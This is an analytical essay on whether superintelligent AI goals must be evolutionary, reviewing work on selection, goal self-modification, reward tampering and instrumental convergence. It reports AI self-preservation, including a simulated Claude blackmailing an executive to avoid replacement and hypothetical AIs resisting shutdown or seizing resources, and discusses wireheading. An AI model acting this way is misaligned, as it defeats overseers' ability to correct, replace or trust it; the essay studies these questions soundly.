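# Are the goals of artificial superintelligence inherently evolutionary, and is such an outcome inevitable?

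## What it means to call a goal evolutionary

An artificial superintelligence would far outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers on AI expect such a system to seek survival, replication and resources, much as living things do, because selection favours whatever copies itself best. Others argue that an AI's goals depend on how people design, train, copy and govern it.

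The idea is almost as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. He argued that people were building their own successors and that the supremacy of machines was "simply a question of time". In his account, selection for usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals.

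### Selection without DNA

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable differences between its members affect how many copies or descendants they leave. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the principles don't require genes, and he noted that a population would also evolve if the resemblance came from culture. The argument doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a rising share of the total.

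One of Lewontin's examples involves no organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, some of which copied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, so whether a trait is "fit" depends on the environment.

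Later versions of the list, including Lewontin's own, changed the third item to require that the trait be heritable, rather than fitness itself. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success after that. Biologists now use the term "Lewontin's conditions" for variation, differences in fitness, and heredity.

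Present-day AI offers an example of each. Developers fine-tune the same base model, training it further on narrower data, and the resulting models differ in skills and manner (variation). Some of these models have many derivatives and most have none (differences in fitness). For example, IBM's granite-3.1 had eighteen direct derivatives on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and only two of those had derivatives of their own. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's parameters, so it keeps much of what the parent had learned (heredity).

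The granite figures come from Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, who mapped the family relations of 1.86 million models. They found that related models resemble each other more than random pairs do. The resemblance they measured is mostly in labels such as licence, language and task, not in weights or behaviour, so it is fairly weak evidence about whether models inherit anything like a goal. They also found that two "siblings" are usually more alike than either is to its parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Developers seem to be repeatedly changing models in the same direction. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering of licences.

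If every developer who adapts a model switches it to a more permissive licence, permissive licences will spread even if the models that carry them leave no more descendants than others. This trend is easy to mistake for selection. Godfrey-Smith accepts that natural selection can act on directed variation, but adds that it may then explain less of the result.

Lewontin's conditions also don't specify who or what does the selecting. A breed of dog meets all three, even though people choose which dogs reproduce. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets them too, but argue that this settles little, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. In the textbook cases, variation is plentiful and mostly small, copying is accurate but imperfect, and nobody with foresight steers the outcome. AI development differs from these cases in several ways,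 above all because developers can use foresight to steer it. Boudry and Friederich seem right that the three conditions are easy to meet and that predicting what AIs will be like requires much more.

### Copies, generations and lineages in software

It is usually obvious how to count animals, but a language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and one file can run as thousands of separate instances at once. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) treat instances that share weights and infrastructure as members of one lineage, and cite OpenAI's report of running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem. They describe lineages as replicating through deployment, which starts more instances, and through distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. A copy may therefore be another running instance or another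 stored model, and anyone arguing that AI evolves has to specify which they mean.

A generation is one step from parent to child. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formalizes this as a tree with the pretrained model at the root, where every other model has exactly one parent and each step is one round of fine-tuning. By this count, the granite family of 147 models spanned five generations. A tree can't represent a model made by merging the weights of several others, because that model has two or more parents. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of derivation, but techniques and training data also pass between unrelated models, and Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens as lines of descent intertwine. Here, a lineage means a system together with all its copies and descendants, however they were produced.

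Software generations differ in length, which affects how fitness should be measured. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every individual eventually splits into two, but type A does so faster than type B. If A takes one day and B takes two, A grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Each individual leaves two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness, yet A takes over the population. A developer that releases a successor every three months has the same kind of advantage over one that takes a year.

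Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants a system leaves. For AI, counting files measures this poorly, because copying a file takes almost no resources and a stored model does nothing until it is run. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) measures a program's fitness by the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. This measure is better, but it assumes that humans control the allocation. If AI systems could obtain computing power themselves, the amount their descendants received would still matter, but humans would no longer set it.

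### How a 1% advantage becomes a majority

Suppose one AI system in 1,000 carries a variant with 1% higher fitness, so it leaves 101 descendants for every 100 that an ordinary system leaves. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a textbook chapter on population genetics, gives the general case for organisms that carry a single copy of each gene, and the same algebra applies to software that passes on a trait intact.

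It is easiest to follow the odds, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. They start at 1 to 999. Each generation multiplies them by 1.01, whether the population as a whole is growing or shrinking. Carriers draw level when the odds reach 1 to 1, which takes *n* generations, where

1.01ⁿ = 999, so *n* = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694.

Carriers remain rare for most of that time. After 347 generations, they are still only about 3% of the population. They reach 50% after 694 generations and 99.9% after another 694. A 10% advantage would shorten the time to reach 50% from 694 generations to about 72.

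The calendar time this takes depends on the length of a generation, a point Hendrycks (2023) makes about AI in general in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. At one generation a year, 694 generations take nearly seven centuries; at one a day, less than two years; and at one an hour, about 29 days.

The calculation leaves out luck. In a model without chance events, a beneficial variant is certain to take over. According to *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, however, random fluctuations can easily wipe out even a very useful variant while it is rare. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* gives a standard formula for the odds. In the simplest case, the chance that a variant with a single new carrier takes over is about twice its advantage, or about 2% here. The variant will therefore probably disappear from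 a population of 1,000, where it starts with one carrier, but is almost certain to spread in a population of a million, where it starts with 1,000.

It also assumes that carriers pass the variant on faithfully. Godfrey-Smith discusses a hypothetical case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealthier individuals have more offspring and wealth is strongly heritable, but children tend to be a little poorer than their parents. The two effects cancel exactly, so the population does not change. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, has a separate term for each effect. In an AI counterpart, a developer would train an unwanted trait out of each new version as fast as the trait spread. Lewontin's conditions would hold throughout, but the population would not change.

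### Three claims that are easy to run together

"AI goals are evolutionary" can mean at least three things.

- The origin claim: an AI's goals came out of a process of selection.
- The content claim: what the AI pursues is its own persistence, its replication, or resources for these. Only a goal with this content is an evolutionary goal in the sense used here.
- The population claim: whatever individual AIs want, the population comes to consist of good replicators.

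None of these claims implies the others. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, which Boudry and Friederich call the opposite of selfishness. Selection shaped these dogs' dispositions, but not into drives to dominate or multiply. Conversely, a programmer could make self-preservation an AI's objective without any selection. Spiegelman's RNA fits the population claim but has no goals.

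The word "selfish" causes much of the confusion. Richard Dawkins called genes selfish as a metaphor for the fact that genes persist when their effects help them to persist. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could say the genes of cocker spaniels use floppy ears to manipulate breeders. This is not strictly false, but it explains nothing that the breeders' tastes do not already explain, and it does not mean that the spaniel intends to manipulate anyone. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's information at others' expense, with or without intent. Boudry and Friederich call an AI that understands its own situation selfish if its continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, so an AI can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs.

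The content claim has a weaker form, about instrumental goals, and a stronger form, about final goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. An AI that resists shutdown to finish a proof has survival as an instrumental goal and should lose interest in survival once the proof is done, while an AI that has survival as a final goal has no such stopping point.

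Much of the dispute is about whether the population claim leads to the content claim. It would if, among systems able to plan, those with the goal of replicating leave more copies than those with other goals. That depends on who does the copying. If people copy whichever model serves them best, a model whose only goal is to serve them may replicate as well as any other. Butler kept the two claims separate. His machines come to rule the world without ambition, jealousy or avarice.

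### Four strengths of claim

Each of these claims can also come in four strengths, and an objection that is fatal to one may leave another untouched.

A *necessary* outcome would hold for every possible superintelligence. One coherent counterexample defeats such a claim, even if nobody ever builds the system described.

An outcome is *inevitable given stated conditions* if it must follow wherever those conditions hold. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reads Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement that any trait meeting the three conditions may be expected to evolve. Brandon's example shows that some further condition, such as unbiased inheritance, is also needed. A conditional claim can be true even if its conditions are never met, in which case it gives no information about the future.

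A *tendency that can be resisted* is an outcome that happens if nobody acts against it. Lewontin describes cancer as natural selection among cells, in which fast-dividing lines crowd out normal ones. In this account, radiation and chemotherapy are ways to lower the relative fitness of the dividing cells. Treatment can sometimes overcome the tendency, but it has side effects.

An outcome is *contingent on choices* if there is no such default. People have bred some dogs for docility and others, such as pit bulls, for aggression. Breeders used the same method in both cases, and the result depended on what they wanted.

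On this scale Butler was describing a tendency, although his "question of time" sounds like inevitability. He made the outcome conditional on machines developing reproductive organs of their own, since until then they depend on people for the continuance of their species. He also called for the immediate destruction of every machine, which makes sense only if people can still prevent the outcome. But he was unsure whether the time to resist had already passed, and added that if destroying the machines proves impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

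## Must a superintelligence have evolutionary goals?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that an intelligence designed by people will stop doing anything once it is clever enough to tamper with its own goal. He claims that only evolved intelligence stays active, and that its goal is always ultimately to persist. If he is right, every superintelligence that keeps acting must have an evolutionary goal.

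### A puzzle solver that gives up

Menezes defines intelligence as the ability to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Designers write such functions explicitly, as they do for a chess program. Evolution's utility function is implicit. Lineages that replicate successfully continue and the rest die out, so the function in effect measures persistence. Hunger, pain, loneliness and the desire for status evolved in humans as rough guides to persistence.

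His next premise is that the AI's own program includes its utility function, or at least the means of consulting it. Designers can try to lock the function, but a superintelligence can by definition find workarounds that no human thought of. Sooner or later, the AI will be able to rewrite the function.

Menezes uses a sliding-blocks puzzle to illustrate what happens when an AI can rewrite its own scoring rule. A grid of nine cells holds eight numbered blocks and one gap, and the task is to slide the blocks into order. An ordered grid scores 100 − *n*, where *n* is the number of moves so far, and any other grid scores −*n*. In his example two moves solve the puzzle, so the best possible score is 98. But if the AI can change the rule so that every grid scores infinity, it can get the highest possible score without moving a block. It makes the change and becomes inert. Menezes holds that the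 same will happen to any system that maximises a utility function, whatever its task.

He argues that evolved intelligence escapes this fate because evolution keeps up the pressure to persist. A designed superintelligence, however, might start an evolutionary process of its own before it rewrites its goal, and stronger protection of its utility function would give it more time to do so. Paradoxically, he concludes, this protection would make the AI more dangerous. He cautions that conscious beings may behave in ways that utility maximisation can't explain.

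Designed and evolved systems differ less than they seem to, because an evolved superintelligence could presumably edit its equivalent of hunger or ambition, just as a designed one could edit its scoring rule. Selection would then remove the evolved system only if there were others to take its place, so it would not preserve these drives in a lone superintelligence. Even if the rest of the argument works, it applies only to populations in which Lewontin's conditions hold.

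### Judging a new goal by the old one

The 98 and the infinity come from different scoring rules, so the larger number doesn't show that the AI would gain anything. Similarly, measuring a man in centimetres instead of metres changes the number from 1.8 to 180 but doesn't make him taller. Whether an AI would rewrite its goal depends on which rule it uses to judge the rewrite.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out mathematically. They assumed that an agent can make any change to itself at any time, which grants Menezes everything he says about locks. They then compared three kinds of agent:

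- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes in itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

Their definitions give values for Menezes's puzzle. In their model, an agent can act on the world and rewrite itself in the same step, so the rewrite takes no extra moves.

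| Agent | Value of solving the puzzle | Value of rewriting the rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 98 | infinity | Rewrites the rule |
| Ignorant | 98 | 98 | May do either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 98 | 0 | Solves the puzzle |

The realistic agent foresees that its rewritten self would leave the blocks alone. By the rule it has now, an unsolved grid with no moves made scores 0, so it has no reason to make the change. (Everitt and colleagues cap utility at 1 per step, so their tampered function returns 1 instead of infinity, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

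Everitt and colleagues' general proof goes step by step. If an agent has acted optimally so far by its original utility function, it will reject any successor that would do worse by that function in some situation that might arise, because adopting it would lower the expected score. The agent therefore acts optimally at the next step too, and so on indefinitely. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of the result, for an agent that changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that this restriction isn't needed.

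They describe the good performance of realistic agents as "nearly tautological", but the realistic agent is still a counterexample to Menezes's conclusion. He makes a claim about every designed superintelligence, and the realistic agent is a coherent design to which it doesn't apply. He argues from the premise that an AI *can* rewrite its goal to the conclusion that it *will*, without establishing a motive. The protection paradox is also much weaker, since a realistic agent isn't trying to get around the protection.

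A realistic agent might still stop once it has solved the puzzle, because it has nothing left to do. But some goals, unlike puzzles, can't be completed, so an agent whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi would always have more to do.

### Agents that do tamper with their goals

Menezes's argument does fit hedonistic agents, and these aren't far-fetched. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is to maximize the number in the register, the robot can skip the chess and increase the number directly. If the function refers to games actually won, tampering with the register achieves nothing. The inert AI therefore results from one way of specifying a goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect reward, can produce hedonistic agents.

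Even a hedonistic agent may not become inert. If the new function gives the top score to every possible future, including those in which someone switches the agent off, the agent has nothing to protect and Menezes's prediction seems right. But if the agent has to keep running to collect its score, or if someone might change the function back, it has a reason to defend itself. Everitt and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, and call the agent in the second, worse case a "survival agent".

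Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examines a related case, in which an agent tampers with its inputs rather than its goal. Four idealised agents have access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose what it observes. The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, a probability of two thirds is enough. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also use the box, because their utility functions also depend only on what they observe.

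Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agents' code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the reward-seeking agent's program was a "simpleton" program that always received a reward of 0. Because the box supplied full reward, the agent could lose reward only by losing its own code, so the best strategy for collecting reward was also the best strategy for surviving. The agent had no ancestors, rivals or offspring, yet it behaved like a creature that evolution had shaped to survive because its goal was badly specified.

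Their fourth agent sought knowledge, and it avoided constant use of the box because it would learn nothing about the world from observations it had written itself. It is a second counterexample to Menezes, since it neither becomes inert nor has survival as its goal. The proof about realistic agents doesn't cover tampering with observations, and Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that keeps its utility function might still corrupt the information it feeds into that function.

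### When goals drift anyway

The proof also assumes an agent that never makes a mistake in choosing the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption and found that small errors can compound. Their agent values a reward less the further away it is, by a factor γ per step, and each of its choices may fall short of the best one by up to ε. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, the most it can lose is

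min( ε / γ^(*t*−1), 1 / (1 − γ) ),

where 1/(1 − γ) is the largest total value any agent could obtain.

If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the largest possible value is 10, and the worst-case loss starts at 0.01, a thousandth of that. It then grows by about 11% per step, and by step 67 the agent may have lost everything. This can happen because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 5 that begins sixty steps from now counts as a loss of about 0.01 today, small enough for the agent to overlook when it changes itself.

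Other flaws don't compound in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.2 however long the agent runs, because it keeps acting on its slightly wrong goal and has no reason to make that goal worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues also assumed that nobody corrects the agent. Their result shows that goal preservation isn't guaranteed for any real system, since no real system optimises perfectly. But an agent whose goal drifts by accident could end up with any other goal, and nothing in the mathematics favours inertness or survival. To explain why drift would lead to evolutionary goals, one has to add selection among the agents that have drifted.

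A perfectly rational agent would also change its goal on purpose in some cases, and Omohundro lists three. A goal might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for having a different one. Part of a goal might take more resources to store than it is worth. Or an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it. None of these cases leads to inaction in general, or to survival as a final goal.

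*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it seems less damaging to the prediction that agents will preserve their goals. An agent that chooses by expected effect on paperclips will rank "stop wanting paperclips" low, because it still wants them when it chooses. Either way, the objection doesn't help Menezes, because removing a reason against changing a goal doesn't create a reason to change it.

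### Persistence as an aim and as an effect

Menezes also concludes that an evolved intelligence's goal is "always reducible to persistence". He calls the goal of persisting "almost tautological", because successful replicators are by definition the ones that keep replicating. But if persistence is only what successful lineages have in common, it is an effect rather than a goal, and Menezes has established only the population claim.

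Menezes needs more than this, because he predicts that an evolved superintelligence's drive to persist "will ultimately override any other concerns". That would make persistence an aim that wins every conflict with other aims. Humans are the only evolved intelligence at human level that we can check, and they don't fit this prediction well. People use contraception and risk their lives for strangers. Evolution gave them guides that raised their ancestors' reproductive success on average, and they follow those guides even where they no longer have that effect. Menezes could reply that selection will eventually remove such people. He may be right, but that is a prediction about which kinds of people will be common in the distant future, and it doesn't show that anyone living now has persistence as a final goal.

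He also grants that the picture is less clear when people set up the evolution. In genetic programming, where programs compete and the best ones reproduce, a program persists by solving the problem its designers chose. "Persistence" is then compatible with many aims, including useful ones.

### One ultimate goal, or any goal at all

The software developer Anthony Berglas reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, where he argues that every agent has exactly one ultimate goal, which is to exist. He says that the genes of apple trees have the goal of existing, and that the trees make juicy apples only to get people to look after them. In his view, an AI likewise makes paperclips only because people would otherwise switch it off.

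His main argument is about what happens once people lose control. If several superintelligences all make paperclips, an error could leave one of them with only the goal of existing. Because it no longer uses resources on paperclips, it gets better at surviving than the others over time and displaces them. He compares giving an AI any other goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but the slightest disturbance will knock it over, and it won't get up again by itself.

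His target is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's examples include an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, such as that a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stresses that he is describing what is logically possible, so the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy.

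Berglas and Bostrom are therefore mostly addressing different questions. Berglas's story begins with several superintelligences that want to make paperclips, a combination of intelligence and goal that Bostrom says is possible. Berglas then describes which of them would survive. This population claim requires several competing AIs, an error that changes one AI's goal, copies that inherit the change, and paperclip production that uses enough resources to affect which AIs survive. The process wouldn't start with a single AI, or with AIs that detect and repair such errors.

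The pencil comparison leaves out this last possibility. A pencil has nothing to push it back upright, whereas a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense works to keep the goal it has. The results on imperfect agents show that it can fail, so Berglas may still be right about some AIs over very long periods, but the cause would be those failures rather than an unopposed pull like gravity.

He also uses "goal" loosely, applying it to genes, toasters and amoebas, and says a paperclip AI's motive need not be a conscious choice any more than the apple tree's is. Anything that exists because it does something useful would then have existence as its goal. In this sense of "goal", his thesis is hard to deny, but it no longer conflicts with Bostrom's, which is about final goals.

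Menezes expects an AI that is no longer bound by its designers' goal to do nothing, whereas Berglas expects it to fight for survival. Either outcome is possible for an individual AI, but those that fight for survival come to predominate only in a population, where the inert ones disappear.

### Survival as a means to something else

An AI might seek survival and resources without any selection. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot, if it were powerful enough and its designers were careless, would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, all in order to play more and better chess. He calls such tendencies "drives" and says that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". On the scale of claims set out earlier, that makes them a tendency that people can resist.

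Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. An agent that places no value on its own survival will still usually have a reason to survive if its goal extends some way into the future, because surviving lets it keep working towards that goal.

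An AI with modest goals won't necessarily behave modestly. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep using more resources to recheck the count, as long as checking has no downside for it. An AI that cares only about its home planet could still have reason to send out self-replicating probes, because material from elsewhere would let it build better computers and stronger defences. To an outside observer, this would look just like the spread of a successful organism, because the AI would persist, replicate and capture resources, even though its final goal was none of these.

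Forcing an AI to choose between its survival and its goal could show whether it values survival only as a means or as a final goal. Suppose an AI that calculates digits of pi could hand over its hardware to a faster program with the same goal. It should accept and let itself be deleted if survival is only a means, but refuse if survival is a final goal. Bostrom makes the related point that keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can move between machines and make exact duplicates, so losing one copy may not matter to it, while losing the goal would.

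In practice, an AI that needs all the available electricity to calculate pi is as dangerous as one whose goal is to multiply. The distinction between survival as a final goal and survival as a means to another goal matters more for the question of inevitability, because the two have different causes and so different remedies. Ending competition between AIs would remove the selection pressure towards survival as a final goal, but it would not affect an AI that needs to survive to finish its work.

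The scope of the thesis is disputed. Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, accepts that intelligence and goals are independent but denies that a survival drive comes with intelligence. A chess program doesn't resist being switched off a move before checkmate, because its "goal" is confined to the game. He recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that remain subject to further instructions. He also suggests setting a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

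This is a fair objection to the claim that survival drives are inevitable, but it has less force against Bostrom's thesis, which covers only goals that extend into the future. It is harder to say whether such limits would hold in a very capable system. Omohundro expects an AI to treat any barrier between it and its goal as a problem to solve, and an AI penalised for resisting a shutdown order could still prevent anyone from giving the order. Limiting the goal itself looks more promising than penalising the behaviour, since an AI with nothing to gain after today has no reason to protect its future. But people also want AI to carry out long projects, which require goals that extend into the future.

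Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more technical difficulty. The argument relies on the idea that survival or resources "promote" an agent's goal, but philosophers disagree about what counts as promoting a goal. Until someone settles that, it is unclear how many goals would give an AI reason to acquire power.

A model might also show survival-seeking behaviour by a third route, through imitation. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude learned that a company executive planned to replace it, and threatened to reveal his affair unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry thinks Claude was using patterns learned from human writing to continue a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail. If he is right, the behaviour shows neither an evolved drive nor a calculated means to an end. He agrees that it would still be a reason to keep such a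 system away from people's email and bank accounts.

### Goals that come from users

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks that present AI has no goals of its own, so these arguments don't apply to it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to the need of living things to keep producing their own parts or die. Natural selection has equipped them with "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for selection itself. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has no comparable mechanism. If the power fails, it does nothing to restore it. Its goals come from the people it produces answers for, and developers and users select it for usefulness, a process close to domestication. Heylighen concludes that it has no motive to survive or dominate.

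Heylighen makes a good case that present models weren't built around survival the way animals are. This counts against inferring an AI's motives from those of animals. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. An AI that gets its goal from a user still has to keep running to achieve it, and this matters more the longer the task takes. In Heylighen's own example, an AI trying to save its user's job might dig up incriminating information and blackmail the user's boss. He thinks guardrails can prevent this, which amounts to saying that people can counteract the tendency.

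Heylighen's other argument starts from the limits of computation. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and real life offers far more. No physical system can examine all the possibilities, so an intelligent one has to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant (the frame problem). Heylighen argues that deciding what is relevant requires values, and that language models get theirs from human writing. Knowledge and values would then be inseparable, and the orthogonality thesis would fail. He says a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

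The best reply to Heylighen is that an intelligent system needs some way to decide what is relevant, but this need not involve human values. Chess programs play superbly without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. They use rules to pick out promising positions, and these rules reflect only what helps win at chess. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would need an equally good way to judge what helps make them. Heylighen's argument may show that today's language models are unlikely to have alien goals, but this is a narrower claim than the one Bostrom denies. Even these models' knowledge doesn't come with good values firmly attached, since Heylighen says they need guardrails against users who ask for help building a bomb.

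He also uses the frame problem to argue against instrumental convergence. An AI that set out to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, along with all the ways its countermeasures might interfere with one another. The list never ends, so no intelligence could complete the task. He considers it astronomically unlikely that an AI would pursue such goals to the point of exterminating humanity.

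But the thesis only requires an AI to notice a few obvious obstacles, such as a person about to switch it off. Humans can't solve the frame problem by brute force either, and they still save money and avoid getting killed. If anything, an agent that can't foresee everything that might go wrong has more reason to want general-purpose resources, since they would help with most problems.

Heylighen accepts that AI could acquire evolutionary goals. If AI agents could replicate on their own and their copies varied, he expects that selection would favour whichever made the most copies, and that they might come to compete with humans for electricity. He thinks this outcome depends on independent reproduction, whereas Menezes and Berglas treat it as unavoidable. He also describes reinforcement learning as a form of selection, which strengthens successful responses and weakens the others. This kind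 of selection preserves ways of responding within a system that people built for their own purposes.

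## Does training by selection make an AI want what it was selected for?

People use contraception because natural selection gave them sexual desire and affection for their children, not a wish to reproduce as much as possible. Many people want children, but hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as they can.

Developers select AI models for high scores in training. If the analogy with evolution holds, a model will acquire whatever dispositions earned high scores, and these may have other effects once conditions change. But one important difference is that early humans couldn't aim at fitness because nobody had thought of it, whereas language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train and score such models. An AI could therefore learn to aim directly at the score.

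### What training keeps

*Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) explains reinforcement learning with a simulated creature called a spark. Two of its four neurons act as eyes and two move its flippers, and three numbers determine how they work together. The spark's score is the amount of light it encounters. Before each trial, the program changes the three numbers slightly at random. If the trial goes better than earlier ones, the numbers shift in the direction of that change. Over many trials, the spark learns to steer towards the light. Nothing in its four neurons represents the score, so the spark can hardly want a high score.

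Language models first go through a different kind of training, called pretraining, in which they predict the next word, or piece of a word, in existing text. A model's error, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If *p* rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 1.39 to 0.69. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This involves one model and no competing variants, so it isn't natural selection in Lewontin's sense.

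Reinforcement learning comes closer to selection. The model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because it chooses words partly by chance. A grader, usually another program, scores them. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a coding problem pass the tests and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted weights.

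Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection hold, at least loosely, for a model's behaviors in training: attempts vary, some score better, and later attempts resemble the successful ones. But the behaviors only become more common within a single model. The model itself has no offspring, and it isn't eliminated when an attempt fails.

Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that developers now run reinforcement learning across about a million environments, which are tasks with a way to score attempts, and that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing power than pretraining. One model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks.

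### Weights and procedures in place of organisms

Eric Drexler, who has long written about the future of technology, thinks this kind of selection gives AI no reason to have an animal's drives. He first made the argument in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025) and revised it as *The Resource Frame* (2026). An animal must live long enough to reproduce to pass on its genes, so its mental abilities all evolved to serve survival and reproduction. In machine learning, training keeps weights that reduce the loss, and researchers keep network designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and data that leads to the behaviour they want. No one scores a system at any of these levels on whether it keeps itself in existence.

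Drexler adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Accumulating knowledge also doesn't require an individual that survives. Many copies of a deployed system can pool their experience through shared updates to their weights, and the knowledge persists even if the individual copies don't.

Drexler also argues that in gradient descent even a failed intermediate version supplies information about how to improve, whereas in evolution a failed organism contributes nothing except the removal of its genes. This contrast seems overdrawn, because removing genes is part of how a population learns. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) analyses selection as a learning process through which a population gathers information about its environment. Drexler's point about what gets selected is stronger,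 because it doesn't depend on how efficiently either process learns.

However, an AI could develop a drive to survive even if survival isn't part of its training objective. Evolution has no objective, yet it produced animals that flee from predators, because those that fled lived longer. A disposition spreads if it helps bring about its own continuation. Dispositions inside a network can do this too, since those that lead to high scores gain influence over what the network does.

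Drexler accepts that AI can acquire survival-oriented behaviour through reinforcement learning, imitation of human writing, or deliberate design. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers can address it by changing the conditions that produce it. He also argues that his opponents' claim must hold for all sufficiently capable AI, so he needs to show only that some designs stay steerable. That is enough to refute a claim that the outcome is inevitable, but it doesn't establish which designs developers will choose, and they already train agents that work on long tasks with little supervision.

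### Different motives, the same score

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) base their account on dispositions that cause their own selection. Their basic unit is the "cognitive pattern", a computation in the AI that influences its actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change what the AI does across many situations. Reinforcement learning increases the influence of patterns that lead to high-scoring actions.

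Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. This is a minimal sense of wanting, which includes even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code. They don't assume that a network contains anything that looks like a desire. They use motivations to predict what an AI will do in new situations.

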